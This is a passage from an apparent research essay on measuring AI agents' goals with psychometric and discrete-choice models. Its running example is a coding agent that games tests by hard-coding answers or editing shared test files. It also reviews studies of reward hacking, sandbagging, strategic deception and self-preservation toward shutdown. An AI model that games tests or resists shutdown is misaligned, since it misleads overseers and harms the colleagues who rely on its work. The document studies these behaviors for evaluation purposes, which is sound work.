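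Edwards offers two replacements for formative models. A researcher can treat each facet of a construct as a latent variable with its own reflective measures, and model the facets as influences on the general construct. If the construct is only a combination of its facets, the researcher can drop it and relate each facet to the outcomes separately. The second option would suit an evaluator who found that hard-coding mainly hurts a program's users and editing the tests mainly hurts colleagues who share them, because a single "cheating" variable would combine the two effects.

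Edwards had been less critical in his 2000 paper with Bagozzi. They treated formative measurement as potentially viable, although they already noted that some constructs are related to their measures by definition, not by causation.

Bollen and Diamantopoulos answer several criticisms of causal indicators, including that the construct does not exist apart from its indicators and that the indicators are causes, not measures. They think critics' arguments are often circular. The objection about parts and wholes applies mainly to composites, so a defender of causal indicators can accept it.

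However, researchers can't always tell which kind of indicator they have. Bollen and Bauldry list changing jobs, getting divorced and moving house as causal indicators of exposure to stress. A divorce can cause the strain someone feels afterwards, but exposure to stress seems to consist of events like divorce, so Edwards could say that these events, too, are parts of a whole rather than causes of it.

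The dispute matters less for goals than it first appears, because neither side gives a reason to think that hard-coding and editing make up the goal of passing. Edwards rejects all formative models. Bollen and Bauldry accept them, but say that researchers should use theory and knowledge of the subject to decide whether an indicator is a cause or an effect. By that standard, the behaviors that serve a goal are better treated as its effects.

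### Measuring the goal, the conduct or the harm

The same behavior can be an effect of one thing, a part of another and a cause of a third. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* quotes the common view in this literature that constructs themselves are "neither formative nor reflective". Whether or not that holds in general, an evaluator has to decide what to measure before choosing a model.

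| What the evaluator wants to measure | How hard-coding and editing relate to it | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the goal | Effects | A model in which the goal causes behavior through a choice among means |
| Amount of cheating | Parts | A composite, or a count of problems on which the agent used any of the means |
| Harm from cheating | Causes | A causal-indicator model, or a composite weighted by harm |

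These quantities can rank agents differently. Suppose agent A has a goal strength of 0.5 and attempts 20 problems. When it cheats, it edits a test file that its colleagues share, which wastes an hour of their time. Agent B has a goal strength of 0.2 and attempts 100 problems. When it cheats, it does so by hard-coding, which wastes ten minutes of someone's time. On average, A cheats on 10 problems and wastes ten hours, while B cheats on 20 and wastes a little over three hours. A has the stronger goal and does more harm, but B cheats on more problems.

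An evaluator deciding whether to trust an agent with more access should care mostly about the goal, since the agent may have other ways to pursue it in the new setting, while a company deciding which damage to repair first should care about harm. Locking the test file and checking every program for hard-coding might eliminate both the cheating and the harm without weakening the goal.

The same number can measure both an agent's conduct and its goal, but with different margins of error. If agent A cheats on 10 of its 20 problems, that count is exact if the evaluator detected every case. As an estimate of goal strength, 10/20 has a standard error of about 0.11, because an agent with a somewhat weaker or stronger goal could easily have produced the same count.

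### Goals as real causes

The idea of estimating a goal with error assumes realism, the view that a latent variable such as a goal exists whether or not anyone measures it. Borsboom and colleagues argue that ordinary latent variable models require this view, because one can be wrong about a person's position on a latent variable only if the person has a true position. Someone who thinks of the variable as a construction or a convenient summary has more reason to use a formative model.

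They also argue that a latent variable can't be the same thing as a weighted sum of scores. If it were, a test with items a and b would measure something different from a test with items b and c, and it would make no sense to ask whether all three items measure one thing. If a coding agent's goal were such a sum, a battery covering hard-coding and editing could not measure the same goal as one covering editing and heuristic solutions. A realist can say that both measure the goal of passing, perhaps with different accuracy.

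A good fit doesn't show that the latent variable is real, however. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and Wood treated the outcomes as answers to test items. The data fit the Rasch model, a standard latent variable model for yes-or-no items, perfectly, although the outcomes didn't depend on any ability.

Borsboom and colleagues also argue that latent variables support only a limited kind of causal claim. A standard factor model compares different people at one time, so it can at most show that differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores. It doesn't show how any one person arrives at an answer. Einstein's intelligence, for example, is a constant in such a model, so it can't covary with his answers.

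In their view, height differs from intelligence because we know how to change it within one person. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could. Psychologists have no equivalent way to change a person's intelligence. They also can't check whether each person has a fixed probability of answering an item correctly, because that would require repeating the item and wiping the person's memory each time.

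Evaluators of AI systems are better placed on both counts. They can run fresh copies of the same agent on the same problem many times and see how often it cheats. They can also try to change how much passing matters to the agent and see whether hard-coding and editing both become less frequent. Unlike correlations among different agents, this evidence is about a single agent.

Researchers dispute how much depends on this evidence. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) responds to Weinberger's claim that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within individuals. If Weinberger is right, a factor analysis of two dozen AI systems can't show that a goal causes anything until someone also studies what happens inside each agent or how each agent responds to interventions.

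### Dispositions as summaries of acts

Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, proposed that dispositions are only summaries of what people do. On this view, "Mary is arrogant" means that she has performed many arrogant acts over some period, compared with a norm. The acts can look quite different and don't need to correlate. The basic measure is a count of all the acts in the category.

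To find out which acts belong to a category, Buss and Craik asked students to think of people they knew and list acts of theirs that showed a trait such as dominance. Other judges then rated how good an example each act was. Forbidding someone to leave the room was among the most typical acts of dominance, and walking ahead of everybody else was among the least typical. The average ratings were mostly reliable, but individual judges often disagreed. The average agreement between raters ranged from 0.12 for agreeable acts to 0.44 for quarrelsome ones.

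An evaluator could use the same procedure to decide what counts as cheating. Judges would probably rate editing the test file as a very clear case and a heuristic solution as a doubtful one. The resulting count would be a sensible measure of conduct even if the acts were only weakly correlated.

Buss and Craik deny that a disposition explains the acts it summarizes. They compare dispositions to the brittleness of glass. Glass shatters because of its molecular structure, and calling it brittle adds only that it shatters easily. Goal strength is just the probability that an agent pursues a goal, so it is more like brittleness than molecular structure. A realist about goals should therefore say that the cause of the cheating is some state of the agent that makes it this likely to pursue the goal and directs both behaviors.

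The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose an agent hard-coded answers on 30 of 100 problems and edited the test file on another 30. An evaluator who knows only these counts then locks the file. If the agent keeps hard-coding at the same rate, it will cheat on 30 of the next 100 problems, but if it keeps cheating at the same overall rate, it will cheat on 60. The evaluator can't choose between these forecasts from the counts alone. To expect 60, the evaluator has to believe that the two behaviors serve the same goal.

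Buss and Craik's earlier paper *The frequency concept of disposition* discusses "purposive-cognitive concepts" as another way to think about dispositions, and in 1983 they listed motivational theory among the possible explanations for the regularities in act counts. Their approach is therefore compatible with goals as causes, but a count of acts does not measure such a cause without a theory of what the acts are for.

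### What it takes to attribute a goal from behavior

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure an AI system's goals objectively. They examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its behavior by assuming it is optimizing for that goal. For example, a mouse that keeps moving toward the cheese in a maze is directed toward cheese, unlike one that wanders at random.

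This definition assumes a setting in which the goal affects behavior. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese may behave like one that doesn't. The definition also assumes some way to separate wanting from ability, since a mouse that can't smell the cheese may wander even if it wants it. If a test file is locked, or a coding agent doesn't know how to find it, the agent's failure to edit the file is also little evidence about its goals.

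The objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. The coding agent might want to pass the tests, to please the user or to finish quickly. Interventions can rule out some of these. If the agent stops cheating when the user can no longer see the test results, passing them probably wasn't its final goal. But someone can always add another detail to the description of a goal, so no finite set of interventions will single out one goal.

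Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. Their examples do not justify a conclusion this strong. Evaluators do choose which goals to consider, and several descriptions may predict an agent's behavior equally well. But whether hard-coding doubles when the test file is locked does not depend on the evaluator, and a good description of the agent's goals has to account for it.

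They also tried to detect goals from networks' weights. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting artificial data points, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This supports their view that networks can implement the same goal in many ways, but different weights can also produce identical behavior, so a classifier may miss a goal that is there. The tasks were also very different from choosing how to pass a test.

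### What follows if goals are only useful summaries

Someone who thinks of goals as useful summaries can measure conduct with a composite, which need not be internally consistent, but has little reason to use a factor model. Borsboom and colleagues ask why anyone who only wants to summarize data should take the weights from a theory about underlying causes. Principal components would be a more natural choice, but when behaviors substitute for one another, the largest components may discard the total that the evaluator wants. Setting the weights in advance avoids this problem.

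The evaluator would also have to accept that, if two test batteries cover different means of pursuing a goal, there is no fact about which score is closer to the agent's true goal. The scores could still contain detection and sampling errors, but these would be errors in measuring how often the agent performs the listed acts.

A summary can include frequencies from more than one setting. For example, it could record that an agent cheats on 60 of 100 problems when both means are available, on 60 when the test file is locked, and on none when passing no longer matters. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly propose using simulations to study how behavior changes under different constraints, without assuming mental states. For the conditions already tested, such a summary predicts as well as a theory of goals. But if goals are real causes, we also have reason to expect the agent to use a means that the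 tests didn't cover. A summary of past acts gives no such reason unless its user generalizes from the other means, which amounts to treating the goal as something more than the acts observed so far.

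## Which models keep the goal as the cause and let its means compete?

If a goal causes several behaviors that can replace one another, a measurement model has to let them compete. Analysts can do this by giving a factor model different indicators, relaxing its assumption that errors are uncorrelated, or replacing it with a model of how agents choose.

### One score for each problem

The smallest change keeps the factor model but gives it one function-level score per programming problem, instead of separate scores for hard-coding and editing.

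This restores local independence. An agent with goal strength g scores 1 on each problem with probability g, whatever it did on the others. If goal strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scores on any two problems correlate at (1/12) / (1/4) = 0.33. Scores for hard-coding alone would correlate at only 0.11 between problems, even if no agent preferred one means to the other. With 20 problems, Cronbach's alpha for the function-level scores is 0.91, which equals the actual reliability of their total. Alpha was 0.73 for separate counts of hard-coding and editing on the same problems.

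Research on human motives also shows that alpha depends on what the analyst treats as an item. In a picture story exercise, people write stories about pictures, and coders score the stories for motives such as the need for achievement. These scores usually have low internal consistency. Gruber and Kreuzpointner (2013), in *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, attribute this to treating each picture as an item. In three data sets, internal consistency was generally higher when they used the score for each coding category as an item instead. The parallel is loose, because they regrouped the scores rather than combining substitutes.

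Function-level scores don't show which means an agent used, and they work best when every problem offers the same means. If some problems allow only editing, an agent that always hard-codes will score zero on them, and its preference for hard-coding will affect the correlations again.

### Negative residual covariances

An analyst who wants to keep a separate score for each behavior can let the errors correlate. The covariance of two behaviors is then

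Cov(x_i, x_j) = λ_i λ_j Var(η) + θ_ij

where θ_ij (theta) is the *residual covariance*, the covariance of the two errors. For two equally likely means on a single problem, the correlation of −0.33 is the sum of 0.11 from differences in goal strength and −0.44 from exclusion. Loadings of 0.33 and a residual of −0.44 would therefore describe the data correctly.

But the analyst sees only the −0.33. Loadings of zero with a residual covariance of −0.33 fit just as well, and so do loadings of 0.58 with a residual covariance of −0.67. Adding more behaviors that address the same problem doesn't help, because with k behaviors and a free residual covariance for every pair, the model has k more unknowns than the data have variances and covariances.

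Data from several problems can identify the model if a behavior on one problem can't substitute for a behavior on another. Hard-coding on one problem doesn't remove the reason to edit the test file on the next, so the analyst can set the residual covariances between different problems to zero. Three problems with two behaviors each give 21 variances and covariances and only 15 unknowns. If agents have no preference between the two behaviors, all the correlations between problems are 0.11, which gives loadings of 0.33. The correlation of −0.33 within each problem then gives a residual covariance of −0.44. The analyst needs each agent's results on each problem, not just the agent's totals.

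Stable preferences require a second latent variable. With the strong preferences used earlier (α = 1), a model with a goal factor that loads 0.33 on everything and an unrelated preference factor that loads 0.47 on hard-coding and −0.47 on editing fits the correlations between problems. The earlier model, with one factor for hard-coding and another for editing, fits them equally well. The two models are the same solution in different coordinates, so preferring the goal factor requires a theory of what the behaviors are for.

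A residual covariance is also the same for all agents, although exclusion matters more for agents with stronger goals. With two equally likely means, the covariance between them on one problem is −0.01 among agents with a goal strength of 0.2 and −0.20 among those with a strength of 0.9. The model still does not predict what an agent will do if an evaluator removes one of its means.

### The multinomial logit

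A choice model does give such a forecast. It assigns each option a *utility*, a number for how attractive the option is to the agent. In the most common version, the multinomial logit, the probability that an agent chooses option i is

P(i) = exp(U_i) / Σ exp(U_j)

where the sum runs over all the options available. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, derives this formula from an agent that always picks the option with the highest utility, where each utility is a fixed baseline plus random variation from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. U_i is the baseline, measured in units of the size of the random variation.

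Suppose that hard-coding and editing the test file each have a utility of 2 and that inaction, which here means not cheating, has a utility of 0. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the agent uses each means with probability

7.39 / (7.39 + 7.39 + 1) = 0.47

and cheats on 94 percent of problems. If an evaluator locks the test file, editing drops out of the sum. The probability of hard-coding becomes 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.88. An agent with two independent habits would go on hard-coding at the old rate:

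| | Hard-coding, both means available | Hard-coding, file locked | Any cheating, both means available | Any cheating, file locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 47% | 88% | 94% | 88% |
| Independent habits | 47% | 47% | 72% | 47% |

To make the goal a latent variable, write the utility of each means as

U_i = G + m_i

Here G is how much the agent's goal adds to the utility of every means, and m_i is how easy or appealing the agent finds means i. A stronger goal makes all the means more attractive compared with inaction, but they still compete because the agent picks only one option. If agents sometimes both hard-code and edit, the analyst can add "both" as an option.

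Choices depend only on differences between utilities, so adding the same number to every utility, including that of inaction, doesn't change them. The analyst therefore has to fix one utility, usually by setting that of inaction to 0. Raising G by 1 and lowering every m_i by 1 also leaves the choices unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the average m_i as well.

A harder problem is that an agent whose choices are twice as random behaves as if all its utilities were half as large. In the example, it would cheat on 84 percent of problems instead of 94 percent. An evaluator who saw only the 84 percent couldn't tell whether the agent cared less about passing or chose more randomly.

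### Close substitutes and the nested logit

In the logit model, the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the utilities of those two options, a property economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In the coding example, hard-coding is 7.39 times as likely as inaction whether or not the test file is locked. According to *Logit* (Train 2010), the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce first derived the logit formula from this property in 1959.

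This is unrealistic for close substitutes. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021) gives a standard example from the economist Gerard Debreu. A commuter takes a red bus half the time and a train half the time, and then the city adds a blue bus. The commuter will probably still take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. The logit predicts a third for each, because it has to keep the red bus and the train equally likely.

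The logit makes the same error when an option is removed. Betancourt points out that if the city withdraws the red bus, its riders should move to the blue bus, but the logit predicts that some will drive. It also predicts that locking the test file will make some agents give up cheating, even if hard-coding would serve them equally well. The predicted drop in cheating is small for an agent that cheats on 94 percent of problems. It is larger for the earlier agent with a goal strength of 0.6, which hard-codes on 30 of 100 problems, edits the test file on 30 and does neither on 40. With the file locked, the logit predicts that this agent will hard-code on 30/70 = 43 percent of problems, not the 60 percent expected if either means is enough.

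A *nested logit* groups similar options into nests. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* describes it as an upper model for the choice of a nest and a lower model for the choice of an option within it. Put hard-coding and editing in one nest and inaction in another. The value of the cheating nest is

V = (Σ exp(U_i))^s

and, with inaction at utility 0, the agent cheats with probability V / (V + 1). It then chooses between the means by the ordinary logit formula. The exponent s determines how much an extra means adds to the value of the nest. When s is 1, the model is the ordinary logit. As s approaches 0, the number of means stops mattering, which is how the earlier examples treated goal strength.

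The next table shows the predicted rate of cheating after the evaluator locks the file, for agents that use both means equally when both are available.

| Exponent s | Agent that cheated on 94% of problems | Agent that cheated on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary logit) | 88% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 51% |
| Close to 0 | 94% | 60% |

All three versions make the same predictions while both means are available, so no amount of data from that condition could distinguish them. Betancourt notes more generally that analysts can't infer patterns of substitution from a single set of options. The agent that cheats on 60 percent of problems is more informative than the one that nearly always cheats, because the versions differ more in their predictions for it.

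A rise in hard-coding is not enough to prove a common goal. If an agent has time for only one activity per problem, removing editing leaves time for everything else, and under the ordinary logit all the remaining activities increase by the same factor. The evidence for substitution is that hard-coding increases by a larger factor than unrelated activities do. For the 60 percent agent, the ordinary logit multiplies both hard-coding and inaction by 1.43, while perfect substitution doubles hard-coding and leaves inaction unchanged.

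Kovach and Tserenjigmid use this idea to recover the nests from the choices themselves. They call two options similar if the ratio of their probabilities stays the same whatever other options are available. Suppose an agent uses hard-coding, editing and heuristic solutions on 20 percent of problems each and doesn't cheat on the remaining 40 percent. The evaluator then rules out heuristic solutions, and hard-coding and editing rise to 30 percent each. They are still equally likely, but each is now more likely relative to not cheating. Hard-coding and editing therefore belong in one nest and not cheating in another. In practice the ratios are never exactly constant, so Kovach and Tserenjigmid look for the grouping that comes closest to satisfying these conditions.

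The method assumes that each option belongs to one nest, which may be false for behaviors that serve several goals. An agent might edit a test file both to pass the tests and to correct one that it thinks is wrong. A cross-nested logit allows an option to belong to more than one nest, but Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that this model has no testable implications without further restrictions. The analyst would have to decide in advance which goals each behavior serves.

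### Forced-choice questionnaires

Psychologists have long had to measure traits from options that compete. In a forced-choice questionnaire, people choose which of several statements describes them best, for example "I manage to relax easily" or "I am careful over detail". The usual scoring gives points to the trait that the chosen statement reflects. Everyone gets the same total, so nobody can score above average on all the traits, and the scores correlate negatively on average, as behaviors do when time is limited.

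Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, model the comparison itself. Each statement has a utility that depends on one trait and an error, and a person prefers statement i to statement k if its utility is higher at that moment. If i measures trait a and k measures trait b, the probability of choosing i is

P(i over k) = Φ[(c + λ_i η_a − λ_k η_b) / √(ψ_i² + ψ_k²)]

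Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, c is a constant for the pair and ψ_i² is the error variance of statement i. A higher level of trait b makes statement i less likely to be chosen, even if the traits are unrelated. When people rank three or more statements, comparisons that share a statement also share its error. The model derives the resulting error covariances from the choice process, so the analyst doesn't have to add a free covariance for every pair.

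In simulations with two traits, the model's accuracy depended on how the statements were worded. When every statement was positively worded, so that agreeing with it indicated more of its trait, the estimated scores correlated with people's true scores at about 0.35 for positively correlated traits and 0.6 for uncorrelated ones. When some pairs combined a positively worded statement with a negatively worded one, the correlations rose to about 0.87 with 12 statements per trait and 0.92 with 24. Comparing two positively worded statements shows which trait is stronger but gives almost no information about the level of both.

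The same limitation applies to agents. When a coding agent chooses between hard-coding and editing, G is part of both utilities and cancels out, so the choice shows only which means the agent prefers. The choice between cheating and not cheating does reflect goal strength, but only relative to other goals. An agent may refrain from cheating because it cares little about passing or because it cares a lot about writing correct programs.

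A related model explains why measures of real motives can have low internal consistency. In *A dynamic Thurstonian item response theory of motive expression* (2014), Lang assumes that motives compete to appear in each story and that a motive becomes weaker after it has appeared. Lang fitted this model to data from a 1957 study and simulated new data from the fitted model. The simulated motive scores had a reliability of 0.74, even though their Cronbach's alphas were similar to the low values in the real data. The simulation shows that fairly reliable measures can have low alphas, but it does not show that Lang's model is the correct explanation.

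The weakening may last longer than theory suggested. Runge, Lang and colleagues (2018) report in *Improving the Assessment of Implicit Motives Using IRT* that, in two kinds of picture test, a model in which the weakening persisted for the whole test fitted better than one in which it soon faded. Evaluators can avoid this by starting each problem with a fresh copy of the agent. But in one long session, an agent that has already passed a few tests by cheating may be less inclined to cheat again, and then even function-level scores would not be independent.

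### Inferring goals from actions

*Inverse planning* uses a choice model in reverse. The analyst lists candidate goals, calculates how likely each one makes the agent's actions given the options it had, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, options) × P(goal)

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent is the logit agent with utilities of 2 or one that hard-codes on 47 percent of problems from habit. When both means are available, counts of hard-coding would not favor either explanation, because both predict 47 percent. If the evaluator locks the test file, the predicted rate rises to 88 percent under the goal but stays at 47 percent under the habit. Hard-coding on 9 of 10 problems would then be 66 times as likely under the goal as under the habit (0.88⁹ × 0.12 against 0.47⁹ × 0.53, using unrounded probabilities).

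*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies the same idea to sequences of actions. It uses an agent's behavior to estimate a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Many versions assume *Boltzmann rationality*, under which an agent chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. This is the logit formula, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that Boltzmann rationality therefore has the same independence of irrelevant alternatives.

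*LESS is More* (2020) shows how this can distort inferences about goals. If a person can reach a goal by two equally good paths, one on the left and one on the right, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right, nearly identical to the first, lowers the predicted probability of going left to 0.25. An analyst of coding agents would make the same mistake by listing ten slightly different ways to hard-code an answer as ten separate options. The model would then predict frequent hard-coding even from an agent with a weak goal, so the analyst would underestimate the strength of the goal from any given amount of hard-coding.

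Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, tested goal inference on simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 destinations, so a random guess would be right about 4 percent of the time. Inverse planning picked the right destination 35 percent of the time after half the walk, 68 percent after nine-tenths and 93 percent after the whole walk. These figures are close to the best possible because the method correctly assumed that pedestrians take nearly the shortest path. A neural network without that knowledge did about as well after half the walk (36 percent) but much worse at the end (56 percent).

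The simulation also contained substitutes. Its destinations fell into six categories, such as places to get food, and a pedestrian who believed one place was closed chose another in the same category. Doering and colleagues built their network so that they could edit its estimates of what a pedestrian wanted and believed. Replacing the estimated preferences with a preference for another category raised that category's predicted probability by 34 percentage points. But marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones, although the simulated pedestrians never went to a place they believed was closed. The network had learned to predict destinations fairly well without learning much about how pedestrians substitute among them.

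Language models pose a different difficulty, because a distraction can look like a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a stated goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In grids with no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67 percent of runs.

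The agent may simply have learned to associate keys with progress, but an observer who didn't know its instructions might infer from the last result that it wanted keys. If the agent took the other route in all the remaining runs, a Boltzmann model would give the route with the key a utility about 0.7 higher (the logarithm of 67/33). Ability matters too, since the agent's moves became less accurate in larger and more complex grids. Arghal and colleagues conclude that evaluators also need to examine a model's internal representations.

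### Many goals fit the same behavior

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) raises the main objection to inferring goals from behavior. It splits an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation). An observer sees only the policy p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, so behavior can't rule out any goal without assumptions about the planner.

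A coding agent that always cheats to pass the tests could want to pass and be good at getting what it wants. It could also want to fail and always choose the action that serves that goal worst, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule. All three explanations fit every action equally well. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right one, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the fixed rule is even among the simplest explanations.

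More observation solves only a milder problem than this one. If an agent always acts optimally, an observer who sees it in every possible kind of environment can work out its rewards, apart from their zero point and unit. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this result to Amin and Singh. Arghal and colleagues list the assumptions it needs, including that the agent generalizes perfectly to new environments and that the observer can design them. They think the assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models.

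The objection is more serious for some purposes than for others. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that learn what people want in order to provide it, and a machine that mistook a person's wishes for their opposite could do great harm. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent will hard-code when the test file is locked doesn't need to distinguish an agent that wants to pass from one that wants to fail but always acts against that goal, since the two behave identically. But to predict behavior in untested situations, the evaluator needs some assumption about the planner, and a reasonable one is that an agent is more likely to choose an option the better it serves the agent's goals. The logit makes this assumption precise, although the useless keys show that language models also depart from it systematically.

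An evaluator who accepts this assumption can rule out many explanations by varying the available means. A coding agent that edits the test file may want to pass the tests, or it may think they are wrong. Locking the file should lead to more hard-coding only if the agent wants to pass. An agent that hard-codes may just want to finish quickly. If the evaluator lets it submit an incomplete program without penalty, an agent in a hurry should do so, while one that wants to pass should keep cheating.

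An evaluator can't use an agent's choices to distinguish two goals if both give every available option the same utility, apart from a constant. For instance, if passing the tests always brings the user's approval, the agent's choice among ways to pass won't show whether it wants to pass the tests or to get approval. The evaluator has to add an option that brings one without the other. If the user values honesty, for example, the agent could get approval without passing the tests by admitting that the program doesn't work.

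## What have factor analyses of AI test batteries found?

Test batteries for AI systems usually differ from coping questionnaires and infant observations in that evaluators give each test to a new copy of the system, with no memory of the other tests. A coding agent that edits the test file on one problem is therefore no closer to passing the next.

### Where substitution can still appear

When agents start each test fresh, substitution can lower correlations in two ways. If a test offers several means and evaluators score each one, using one means still excludes the others. Between tests, substitution lowers correlations only if agents have stable preferences among means. For example, an agent that habitually edits the test file will score low on a test for hard-coding whenever that test also lets it edit the file.

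Neither effect occurs if each test offers only one means and agents will use a means they don't prefer when they have no other. An agent then cheats with probability g on every problem. If goal strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are n problems for each means, the two counts correlate at n/(n + 2). The table compares this correlation with those from the other designs, for two means that are equally popular overall. "Strong" preferences are those used earlier (α = 1).

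| Design | 1 problem, no preferences | 1 problem, strong preferences | 20 problems, no preferences | 20 problems, strong preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both means available, both scored on the same problems | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.57 | −0.33 |
| Both means available, each scored on its own problems | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.71 | −0.30 |
| One means available on each problem | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

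Batteries that test each behavior in its own scenarios resemble the second or third design, so we should expect mostly positive correlations, even between substitutes, unless agents have strong preferences.

Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted can make an agent more likely to cheat on later problems. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions and later moved them to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. If half of a group had seen a cheat and half had not, cheating on two later problems would correlate at about 0.14 even if the agents were otherwise identical.

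### One general factor for 37 behaviors

Petrova and Burden wrote 904 scenarios, about 24 for each of their 37 behaviors, and sorted the behaviors into six categories, such as honesty and corrigibility (accepting human correction and control). Many scenarios put the system under increasing pressure. In one, a user wants help with financial projections for a business that loses $90 on every customer. The user responds to criticism by citing famous startups and then their own credentials. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with 5 for exemplary behavior. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings on a set of 50 conversations.

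The 37 behaviors had a nearly complete positive manifold, with 95.3 percent of the correlations between them positive. The correlations averaged 0.54 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.94. The first principal component accounted for 60.2 percent of the variance and the second for 7.8 percent. Only the first had a larger eigenvalue than random data would usually produce (22.28, against a threshold of 5.34). Cronbach's alpha was 0.978, about what a mean correlation of 0.54 implies for any 37 behaviors.

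Of the 37 behaviors, 36 loaded positively on the first component, from 0.232 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) to 0.963 for strategic deception. Self-preservation loaded at −0.113. About 31 of the 666 pairs of behaviors did not correlate positively. In the appendix's correlation matrix, self-preservation correlates negatively with most other behaviors, so at most about a dozen of the 630 pairs without it can be negative.

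Petrova and Burden did not test for substitution, although their results look like good evidence against its being widespread. They did not compare alternative means to one goal or remove a means to see whether another replaced it. Each scenario also started afresh, so behaviors that replace one another within a task could still have correlated positively across the battery.

### Why self-preservation stands apart

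Petrova and Burden suggest that self-preservation may be unrelated or even opposed to general alignment. They speculate that this reflects a real tension, because a useful agent has to persist with its goals but also accept interruption and shutdown.

However, the direction of the scoring is unclear. In Petrova and Burden's example of a self-preservation scenario, a user asks whether the system would want its kill switch removed, and a score of 5 means that it clearly supports keeping the switch. On that scoring, a negative loading means that systems that behave better elsewhere are slightly *less* accepting of shutdown. But Petrova and Burden say that systems with high general scores show less self-preservation, which would be right if high scores meant more self-preservation. The loading would then be negative only because of how the scenarios were scored, and reversing the scale would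 make it 0.113.

The appendix gives some evidence of a reversed score. Self-preservation correlates at −0.214 with the behavior called corrigibility. If high scores on both meant accepting human control, we would expect a positive correlation. However, with 24 systems, this correlation is only about one standard error from zero.

Chance could also explain the negative sign. If the 24 systems were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval around −0.113 would run from about −0.49 to 0.30. The largest negative correlation, −0.26 with rejecting harmful system prompts, is the lowest of 666 and would not be statistically significant even if it were the only one tested. Several systems come from the same developers, which makes the estimates even less certain. But chance is unlikely to explain why the loading is so far below the average of 0.74.

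Ceiling effects could explain part of this gap. If nearly every system gets the top score on a behavior, the small differences that remain are mostly noise, so they correlate weakly with anything else.

| Behavior | Average score | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 4.83 | 0.232 |
| Evaluation awareness | 4.83 | 0.365 |
| Harmful content | 4.65 | 0.663 |
| Corrigibility | 4.60 | 0.468 |
| Prefill attacks | 3.17 | 0.493 |
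| Long-horizon sabotage | 3.12 | 0.928 |
| Strategic deception | 2.96 | 0.963 |
| Privacy protection | 2.56 | 0.809 |

Behaviors near the ceiling tend to have lower loadings, though resistance to prefill attacks (in which a user writes the start of the system's answer) is an exception. Petrova and Burden don't list self-preservation among the easiest behaviors, but their list also omits sandbagging. Self-preservation belongs to the corrigibility category, which was the easiest of the six and had the smallest differences between systems. A ceiling effect would weaken its loading but would not make it negative.

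Substitution is the least likely explanation, because arguing against its kill switch in one conversation does not reduce a system's reason to violate someone's privacy in the next. A preference for some means over others could still matter, but then self-preservation should correlate most negatively with other ways of avoiding shutdown, such as deception or seeking power. Its five lowest correlations are instead with harmful system prompts, privacy protection, appropriate autonomy, corrigibility and putting commercial interests before users. None of these is an obvious way to avoid shutdown.

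### How consistency filters treat substitutes

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed existing records of agents working on other people's benchmarks. They collected 345,667 records and selected 27,803 for analysis, from 80 models and 12 types of task. From each record they calculated 318 features: 211 measures of what the agent did, such as how often it planned, and 107 measures of its language, such as how often it wrote "we".

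Before factoring the features, they removed those that did not behave like stable traits:

| Filter | What it requires | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Two halves of a model's runs on the same type of task give similar values (reliability of at least 0.7) | 179 |
| Cross-task consistency | Models that score high on one type of task tend to score high on others (mean correlation of at least 0.3) | 118 |
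| Discriminability | Differences between models account for at least 10 percent of the variance | 79 |

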